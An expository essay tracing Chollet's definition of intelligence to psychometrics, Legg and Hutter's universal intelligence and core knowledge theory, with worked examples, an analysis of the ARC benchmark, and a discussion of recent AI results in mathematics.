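# The sources of Chollet's definition of intelligence: psychometrics, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and core knowledge

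## What is Chollet's definition, and why does it not equate intelligence with skill?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence for comparing AI systems with one another and with people. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A system that masters unfamiliar tasks with little practice and little built-in knowledge counts as more intelligent than one that needs a lot of both to reach the same level. Chollet also published a test with the definition, a set of coloured-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

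Chollet's definition draws on three older bodies of work. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that tests human mental abilities, supplied the practice of judging a broad capacity from many unfamiliar tasks instead of one. Under Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, a machine's score is the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simple environments weighted most. Chollet works in the same branch of mathematics but rejects a single absolute scale for every kind of mind. Core knowledge, a theory set out by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, holds that humans are born with a few separate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Chollet adopted that list as the starting knowledge a fair test may assume.

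### The terms of the ratio

Chollet gives a full formula, but also sums up what each task contributes to it as a rough ratio:

intelligence ≈ (skill × generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

The formula then averages this quantity over the tasks in question, with more weight on the tasks that people value.

Skill is how well a system performs a particular task, such as chess. Chollet attributes skill to what a learning system produces, not to the learning system itself. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games could be intelligent, but a trained network that plays one game and no longer learns has only skill. Chollet borrows the term "ability" from psychometrics, where it means a broad capacity that testers can infer only from results on many tasks.

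Priors are the task-relevant information a system has before it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning. Storing an encyclopaedia of botany barely lowers a program's score when the task is chess, because that knowledge is irrelevant. The amount of experience also depends on the learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a training course and a slow learner needs 100, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one, so slowness lowers the score.

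"Generalization" in the ratio stands for generalization difficulty, which is how far the behaviour needed to pass a test differs from the simplest behaviour that was optimal in training. If that training behaviour also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score, however high the skill. The scope is the set of tasks over which intelligence is measured. Chollet holds that comparing two systems is meaningful only within a scope they share.

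### From local to extreme generalization

Researchers in machine learning usually test generalization by holding back part of the data. For example, they train an image classifier on some photographs and count its errors on others. This tests the system on examples that are new to it, but doesn't account for what the developer already knew and built in. Chollet therefore in effect treats the developer as part of the system being tested. He asks for developer-aware generalization, which means success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before.

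Chollet also grades systems by how far they generalize. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible position does not generalize at all, since no position can be new to it. A system with local generalization, or robustness, can handle new examples from a familiar source, as a classifier does when it sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A system with extreme generalization can handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those it has encountered before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of extreme generalization outside biology, and thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably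 fell short of broad generalization.

### The argument against task performance

In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field as the science of making machines capable of "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet contrasts this with a definition from John McCarthy, another founder, on which AI aims at machines that can handle tasks they "have not been prepared for beforehand". A chess program meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because its makers prepared it for chess. McCarthy supports Chollet's view less than the quotation suggests, though. The wording is a paraphrase by José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI, and McCarthy himself expected generality to come from better stores of knowledge.

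Chollet argues against Minsky's standard on the grounds that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person, but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general capacity to learn that would have served for many other things. A machine may come by the same skill differently. Its developers can rely on priors, by building knowledge of the task into the system, or on experience, by feeding it unlimited data. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

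Chess programs are a historical example of skill that comes from priors. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers expected that a program able to beat every human would need all of these. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves using rules that engineers had written. Chollet concludes that its builders learned little or nothing about human thought, and that neither their knowledge nor their program carried over to anything except similar board games. Playing chess well therefore doesn't show that a program has the general abilities a person would use to learn the game.

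Chollet illustrates the role of data with a thought experiment about a program that has a table of game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry, its nearest neighbour, and plays that entry's move. This is a learning system of a sort, but it generalizes only to situations close to those in the table. Adding entries does not make it generalize further, because that depends on the rule for judging similarity. Yet with enough entries, the program could master any video game that yields unlimited data.

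Chollet's real-world example of skill gained through extensive experience is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. The restriction is more revealing than the losses, because human champions also lose to strategies they have not seen, but a strong human player, as Chollet points out, can play a brand-new character at a high level on the first try. Chollet proposes testing for this ability by training a system on the 16 characters, then measuring how much experience it needs to master others that its developers did not know about.

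Chollet uses the same reasoning to answer an old complaint from AI's defenders. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point. He places the intelligence in the researchers who worked out how to write the program, and treats the program as only a product of their thinking. That is persuasive about Deep Blue, which people designed by hand. A system that learns for itself is a harder case, because part of the process that produces its skill takes place inside the machine.

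### What the argument establishes

The argument shows only that skill is not sufficient for intelligence. A lookup table can score highly with almost no power to generalize, but a particular system with a high score and a vast amount of training may still generalize well. Chollet treats generalization as independent of both priors and data, so more data neither guarantees generalization nor rules it out. He concedes that a learning machine may be intelligent, and that methods derived from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might one day generalize more strongly. He asks only that researchers show this by measuring generalization rather than by winning another game.

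Testers still observe skill under Chollet's definition. An ARC score counts the tasks solved, but the tasks are meant to be new to the system and its makers, which gives testers more control over how the score came about. Chollet also accepts performance as a good measure when the task is the whole purpose. Someone who only wants a machine that plays chess has no reason to ask how efficiently it learned.

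Some later writers reject the separation of intelligence from skill. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model that reliably solves one kind of problem and then has its parameters frozen, so that it can no longer learn. By that paper's definition, the frozen model is intelligent within its domain, and Chollet's efficiency measures a separate dimension. For Chollet, the frozen model is an artifact with skill. The two sides can agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether "intelligent" should describe what a system can do now or what it could learn to do next. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, takes a middle position, accepting efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubting that such a broad notion reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that it does. He presents his definition as one useful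 guide for research among many valid ones. He therefore has less to prove, but he also cannot use the definition to show that Minsky's is false, only that it is badly suited to the pursuit of general AI.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the more technical objection that a definition based on learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. This seems mistaken as stated. Chollet's procedure for comparing two systems fixes a level of skill and counts the experience each needs to reach it, even if the rate of learning varies along the way. The objection does point to a real difficulty, though. One system may need less experience to reach a modest level while another needs less to reach a high level, so the ranking can depend on which level the tester chooses.

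Whether current AI systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that they already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance, and failed under Chollet's. In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, which now runs the ARC tests, also rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It instead defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

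### From deep learning in 2019 to the proofs of 2026

Chollet's 2019 description of deep learning now fits some models better than others. He judged that deep-learning models generalized only locally and were "conceptually similar to a locality-sensitive hashtable", meaning a nearest-neighbour lookup table. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, still takes much the same view of language models that answer directly from their training. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it describes them as limited to memorizing and interpolating. It makes an exception for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and credits them, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, with some fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet had already granted in January 2025, in a remark recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, that a system able to pass ARC has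 something more than "pure memorized skill", though he added that a pass shows rather little about how intelligent the system is. Reasoning models are deep-learning systems, so the possibility he left open in 2019 had come true within about five years.

His remark about AlphaZero needs a similar correction. In 2019 he wrote that he knew of no applications outside board games for AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's learning method to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, and in 2024 AlphaProof combined the method with a language model to prove competition problems in mathematics. In both cases engineers had to set up the new problem as something like a game and train a new system on it. The learning method transferred to new fields, but the trained Go programs did not, and by Chollet's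 account the engineers deserve some of the credit for the transfer.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test. De Toffoli and Duede list several in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: in May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI produced a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and in October it produced hundreds of solutions to other open questions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved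 math's most famous problem*.

No developer could have built these solutions in, because nobody had them. In this respect the results are much better evidence of developer-aware generalization than a victory at Go or Dota 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, rejects the suspicion that the laboratories had simply chosen famous problems that happened to suit machines. He says that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades as a warning sign, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected its solution around 2035.

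The machine's share of the achievement is less clear. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and infers that current AI could not have managed alone. This inference is a conjecture, since the fact that this proof was guided does not show that it had to be. In Chollet's terms, expert hints during the task count as experience, so they belong in the denominator of the ratio.

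In *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) named two conditions under which reasoning models can reliably automate a task: the training data covers the field well, and the task provides a signal the system can use to check its answers. Their examples included gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics written in Lean meets both conditions about as fully as any field could. Yudkowsky draws far more alarming conclusions but describes the reach of the methods in nearly the same way, as anything "you can definitely test". Chollet and colleagues say that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound to knowledge in this way. That is plausible for grid puzzles but overstated for number theory, since human mathematicians also study for years before they can contribute to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

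None of this determines the value of Chollet's ratio. The proofs show very high skill on problems that were new to everyone, so the numerator is probably large. The denominator would have to include all the relevant mathematics the models absorbed in training and whatever they learned while working on each problem, but a finished proof records neither. A system that needed most of the world's written mathematics could produce the same 17 million lines as one that needed only a graduate student's reading list. Distinguishing them by Chollet's method would require learners with comparable priors, a fixed level of skill for all of them to reach, and a measure of the experience each used to reach it.

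## What did Chollet take from intelligence testing, and what did he leave out?

Intelligence testing began in France in the early twentieth century, when the psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted a formal way to tell schoolchildren with mental disabilities from those with behaviour problems. Their scale, the first intelligence test, gave each child many short, varied problems instead of examining one school subject. Chollet begins his account of psychometrics by quoting Binet's description of intelligence as a faculty of "adapting one's self to circumstances". Intelligence testing also produced a statistical theory of general intelligence, which Chollet accepts only in part.

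### The g factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Later researchers have found the same pattern in many countries and with many sets of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained the pattern with a single factor, g, that contributes to performance on every test, but more on some than on others.

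An invented example shows how one factor can produce the pattern. Suppose scores on vocabulary, figure puzzles, arithmetic and memory for digits correlate with g at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Psychologists call these numbers loadings. If the tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

| | Figure puzzles (0.7) | Arithmetic (0.6) | Digit memory (0.5) |
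|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Figure puzzles (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A researcher who sees only the correlations can check whether one factor fits them by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations. If one factor fits, every way of pairing the tests gives the same product, because each product contains the same four loadings. Pairing vocabulary with figure puzzles and arithmetic with digit memory gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168, and the other two pairings, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, also give 0.168. If vocabulary and figure puzzles had something extra in common, their correlation would exceed 0.56 and the products would no longer match. The average of the squared loadings is the share of all variation in scores that g accounts for. Here it is about 44%, within the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac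 give for people.

A perfect fit still does not prove that a single cause exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests could correlate merely because they draw on some of the same mental elements. In his model, the mind contains a vast number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. If vocabulary draws on 64% of the elements and figure puzzles on 49%, the two tests share about 31% (0.64 × 0.49). Their correlation is that share divided by the square root of 0.64 × 0.49, or 0.56. With samples of 36% for arithmetic and 25% for digit memory, the model reproduces the whole table, including the equal products, even though it contains no general ability.

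In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For instance, a larger vocabulary makes a lesson in reasoning easier to follow, and better reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean. In a version with just two abilities, each settles at its own independent potential, K, plus a fraction m of the other's final level:

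x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If the two potentials vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). When the fraction m is one quarter, the correlation is 0.47, which is about what testers observe.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a supposed cause inside the mind. The cause remains in dispute, but the regularity is well established. The g factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment and performance at work.

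### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided mental capacity into fluid and crystallized intelligence. People use fluid intelligence on unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* quotes his description of it as "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations". Crystallized intelligence consists of knowledge and abilities acquired through experience, such as reading. When John Carroll later re-analysed some 450 sets of test data, he found that induction and deduction tasks measured fluid intelligence best. ARC puzzles fit almost exactly his description of an induction task, in which the test-taker has to discover a rule implicit in the materials and then demonstrate the discovery.

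The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines this work into three levels. The g factor is at the top. Broad abilities are in the middle, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts more than 80 of them. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the CHC model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

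Chollet matches these levels to his own scale of generalization. He equates g with extreme generalization, a broad ability with broad generalization across one domain, and skill at a single task with local generalization or none. But CHC groups tests by how strongly people's scores on them correlate, while Chollet's scale ranks situations by how much they differ from what a system has met before. Processing speed, for example, is a broad ability in CHC, but a person can show it by crossing out letters on a page, which involves hardly any novelty. The bottom levels also differ, since testers infer even a narrow CHC ability from several tasks.

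Chollet designed ARC to measure broad rather than extreme generalization. In his own scheme, that puts ARC on the middle level with fluid reasoning, not at the top with g. This fits his description of ARC as a test of fluid intelligence better than his description of it as a benchmark of general intelligence.

### Physical fitness and the limits of g

Chollet also argues that g is not general in an absolute sense, by comparing it with physical fitness. A fitness test might have people sprint, run a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. Chollet expects that the results would all correlate, so an analyst could extract a "physical g" from them. But a high score on this factor would not mean that a person could handle any physical task. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can do far more than that, including climbing Everest, but they are useless on Venus and in most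 of the ocean.

He finds the same pattern in thought. People are good at finding a nearly shortest route through a few points on a flat surface, a problem that resembles navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively not at all in four. Intelligence tests do not reveal such limits, because their designers include only tasks that people can perform and validate the results against things people value, such as success at school. Chollet concludes that g is broad but specific to humans, and that any claim of general intelligence must specify its scope.

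His evidence for the limits is good, but g itself is a poor foundation for a theory of machines, because it describes differences between people. Analysts extract it entirely from how many people's scores vary across many tests. If everybody had identical scores, there would be no g to extract, though each person could reason as well as before. So g is not a property of a single person in isolation, still less of a single machine. Abilities that correlate among humans also need not occur together in a machine; a crane can lift more than any athlete but cannot swim. This is an objection to equating g with extreme generalization, but not to Chollet's definition, since his formula scores one system over a set of tasks and does not use correlations between systems.

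### What he kept and what he dropped

Chollet keeps intelligence testing's battery of unseen tasks. Human testers assume that nobody has practised for the test. Chollet extends this condition to a machine's developers by requiring "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle tasks that neither the machine nor its developers have encountered before.

He also keeps four standards of test design. A reliable test yields the same result for the same system at different times and in different laboratories. A valid test measures what its designers claim, and they can state what a good score predicts. Chollet uses "standardization" to mean that researchers adopt shared benchmarks, which is looser than the usual meaning in psychometrics of uniform procedures and scores set against a reference population. Freedom from bias means that no group gains or loses for reasons unrelated to the ability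 being tested. A test for both people and machines therefore cannot depend on knowledge that only humans acquire, or on reaction time, which would give machines an unfair advantage.

Chollet drops the fixed lists of abilities. Psychologists still disagree about how many there are, and he suspects that the lists are too closely modelled on humans to serve as a template for AI. He also excludes crystallized abilities, arguing that they are hard to distinguish from skills and that a system which learns efficiently should have no trouble developing them. The exclusion follows from his argument about chess. A large vocabulary is a fair sign of intelligence in a person, but not in a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. However, adults learn most new things by building on what they already know, and a test that avoids acquired knowledge shows little about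 how well a system does this.

Chollet also leaves out existing IQ tests, because any developer who can look at the published tests can solve the problems and write the solution into a program. In his view, Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems of the kind found in such tests. Chollet prefers to apply the principles of test design to new tests, an approach with a precedent in Universal Psychometrics, José Hernández-Orallo's project for testing any kind of intelligent system.

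### ARC as an intelligence test

Chollet designed ARC to resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. A typical Raven's item shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern from several options. An ARC task presents a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one of the simpler tasks used in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), the rule is to draw a blue outline around the grey cells. The test-taker then receives a new grid and has to construct the result, including its height and width. Chollet allowed three attempts and gave credit only for an exact answer.

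The original set had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept hidden so that no developer could do what Evans did. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 hidden tasks and reported an estimated 10,000 scores on them. This weakened the protection, because competitors could use changes in their scores to tune programs to those tasks.

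In the first human check, Chollet had three people with high IQs attempt the tasks without conferring, and every task was solved by at least one of them. This proves the tasks are solvable, but is little evidence of how ordinary people would do. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, later tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks. On average they solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the evaluation tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Chollet's claim that a typical person can solve most of ARC without practice therefore holds, although participants failed about a third of the evaluation tasks on average.

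He also guessed that practice would not help people much. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the training tasks to 260 people, who solved about 90% of them under supervision and 80% online. Over the session, they started their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. This is consistent with Chollet's guess, but sessions ran for up to two hours, and fatigue could have hidden some learning.

None of these figures establishes ARC's validity, and Chollet lists among the test's weaknesses that its "test validity is not established". He proposed large studies of how ARC scores relate to CHC abilities and to performance outside the test. Nobody seems to have published a study in which the same people took both ARC and a standard intelligence test, so even the correlation with Raven's matrices remains unknown.

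The nearest substitute comes from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, for which Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people. Scores had no clear relation to occupation, programming experience, mathematical background or self-rated skill at puzzles. The researchers took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving and not specialist knowledge. But the result could also count against the test. Because g predicts educational attainment and success at work, a good test of fluid intelligence ought to show at least a weak relation to mathematical background. The data may have been too noisy to reveal one, since participants described their own backgrounds and attempted about 33 test items each on average.

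Two other findings weaken the first version as a test. Very able people could solve over 97% of its tasks without much effort, so it can barely distinguish between them. And in the 2020 competition, the entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, though the best single entry solved only 20%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) separates performance, the observed score, from competence, the general ability that testers want to infer from it. A program that tries thousands of rules until one works can match a person's score without having that ability.

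*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how much competence ARC could reveal even in principle. It argues that ARC and Raven's matrices mostly test abstraction from what one sees, whereas science and mathematics depend on abstraction with concepts. This objection is fair and limits what a high score means, but it applies equally to a century of human tests that predict academic success quite well.

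Human scores on tests like ARC predict success across human tasks, so Chollet speculated that a program that solved ARC at human level would probably be useful across a similar range of tasks. He had rejected the same inference for chess. Raven's matrices predict what people can do because people solve them with abilities they also use elsewhere, but a machine may not. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. By January 2025, in a remark Willison recorded, he was describing the first ARC as the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* now classifies both it and ARC-AGI-2 as saturated, so researchers can check what else the successful systems can do.

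### A definition that keeps the whole battery

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its level in each. They take their list of abilities from CHC, and Kevin McGrew, one of CHC's main developers, is a co-author. The ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the total, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

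Three of these (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) consist largely of the acquired knowledge that Chollet excludes, and together they count for 30% of the score. They contributed 18 of the 27 points scored by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 29 of the 57 scored by GPT-5. On-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid intelligence, counts for only 10%, so an AI with no fluid reasoning could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's matrices to test part of on-the-spot reasoning, and they regard ARC as a measure of the same ability.

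The definition does cover learning, however. Long-term memory storage includes the capacity to keep acquiring new information, and both models scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the separate scores along with the total. They also admit that equal weights are one choice among many. Nothing in CHC justifies them, since the model describes how abilities correlate and doesn't rate their importance.

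Using human tests on machines also raises the problem Chollet saw in ANALOGY. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that AI systems use strengths in one area to make up for weaknesses in another, for instance by holding large amounts of text in working memory because they cannot store it permanently. A task that isolates one ability in a person may therefore measure a different one in a machine. Aguilera Briones argues that the CHC-based definition and Chollet's measure different quantities. That seems right, since only the CHC-based definition awards points for knowledge itself.

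### Is there a g factor among language models?

Other researchers have borrowed the statistics of psychometrics instead of its tests, treating each language model like a person taking a battery of tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the average for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

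Ilić and Gignac expected to find a separate fluid factor but did not. Their tests could hardly have revealed one, because two of the three they assigned to fluid reasoning were mathematics tests and none used matrices like Raven's. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise the models gained in training. Krakauer overstates their conclusion when he reports that they decided it was achievement.

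Krakauer's analysis suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He interprets the drop as specialization but concedes that samples this small cannot confirm it.

Thomson's objection applies especially strongly to these results. Language models train on overlapping collections of text, so their scores on different tests could rise together because the tests draw on the same material. Newer models also tend to beat older ones at everything, which by itself produces positive correlations. A general factor also cannot distinguish a model that learned more from the same text, which is what matters to Chollet, from one that had more text. Ilić and Gignac found that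 models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. They could not calculate the correlation with the amount of training data because too few developers had disclosed it.

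## How does the definition differ from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the intelligence of an agent as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To arrive at this wording, Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 earlier definitions, then turned the result into a formula intended to apply to people, animals and machines. Chollet finds two ideas in the definition, skill ("achieve goals") and generality ("a wide range of environments"). His formula also draws on algorithmic information theory, but it measures a different quantity.

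### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action, in turn. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player would notice after some rounds and change the guess. Because rewards define the goal, the same framework can represent a chess game or a maze. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, even a random one, as long as its total reward cannot exceed 1.

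There are infinitely many such environments, so a formula cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the series and gives 58.

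Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record prints it. The length also depends on the computer that runs the program, which they call the reference machine.

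Universal intelligence, written Υ, is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The following invented example has only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 20:

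| Agent | Reward in the simple environment (weight 0.125) | Reward in the complex environment (weight about 0.000001) | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Preloaded agent | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The learner misses half the reward because it has to work out the solution, while the preloaded agent starts with the solution and gets the full reward.

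AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible Υ. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Υ as its continuum of intelligence, with AIXI as the endpoint.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

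intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill threshold × expectation of GD ÷ (P + E)]

The value is how much people care about the task, and the threshold is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The expectation averages over the different courses of training that could bring the system to the threshold. A system that reaches it only some of the time loses part of its score.

P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalization difficulty. Chollet measures all three against the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 100 bits long. P is the share of those bits that the system's initial state already supplies. E is the share that new, relevant information supplies, added up over the steps of training. GD is the share still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that was optimal in training:

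GD = H(solution | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

H is Chollet's symbol for Kolmogorov complexity, and the vertical bar means "given". He describes GD as the fraction of the solution "explained by" the training solution and the initial system, but the equation gives the fraction they leave unexplained. The equation must be what he intended, because he also writes that GD is zero when the training solution already passes the test. For priors, "explained by" matches the equation, but the gloss that follows wrongly describes the part left unexplained.

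With value and threshold both set to 1, invented numbers give these scores:

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with few priors | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Learner with extensive priors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Fully preloaded system | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Priors lower the score by increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator. The numerator falls because generalization difficulty (GD) excludes any part of the solution that the initial system already supplies. GD therefore cannot exceed about 1 − P, where P is the priors term.

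### Behaviour and starting state

The preloaded agent has the highest score in the first table and the lowest in the second. Υ depends only on how an agent behaves, so two agents that always act alike get the same Υ, even if one learned its behaviour and an engineer wrote the other's in advance. Chollet's measure also depends on the system's initial state.

Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. An agent with a very high Υ might be just a huge lookup table, and they would still call it intelligent because it could solve a wide range of problems. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that such tables exist. In their version of the measure, which discounts distant rewards, a table of any agent's actions over enough early steps can score arbitrarily close to that agent. The table would be enormous. With four possible inputs at each step,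 20 steps would need more than a trillion entries.

Using many environments therefore makes a complete lookup table impractical. In any single deterministic environment, however, an agent can earn the same reward as any other by replaying that agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes, as Alexander (2019) proved in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. This supports Chollet's case against judging a system by one game, but it is also a good reason for Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments.

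Partial preloading remains a weakness of Υ, because the simplest environments have so much of the weight. In the example above, a developer who builds in the answer to one three-bit environment adds 0.125 to the agent's score, more than any amount of skill at complex tasks could add. Legg and Hutter noticed the related danger that an agent could learn the order of the environments if testers work from the shortest program upwards, so testers must reset the agent each time.

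Υ is still not a score for narrow skill. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter "emphasize ability over adaptability", but Υ does reflect how quickly an agent learns from new data. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent earns reward only by alternating between two actions, and the reward halves with every step. An agent that misses the first five rewards can collect only about 3% of the available total. Υ does not, however, penalize an agent for what it knew beforehand.

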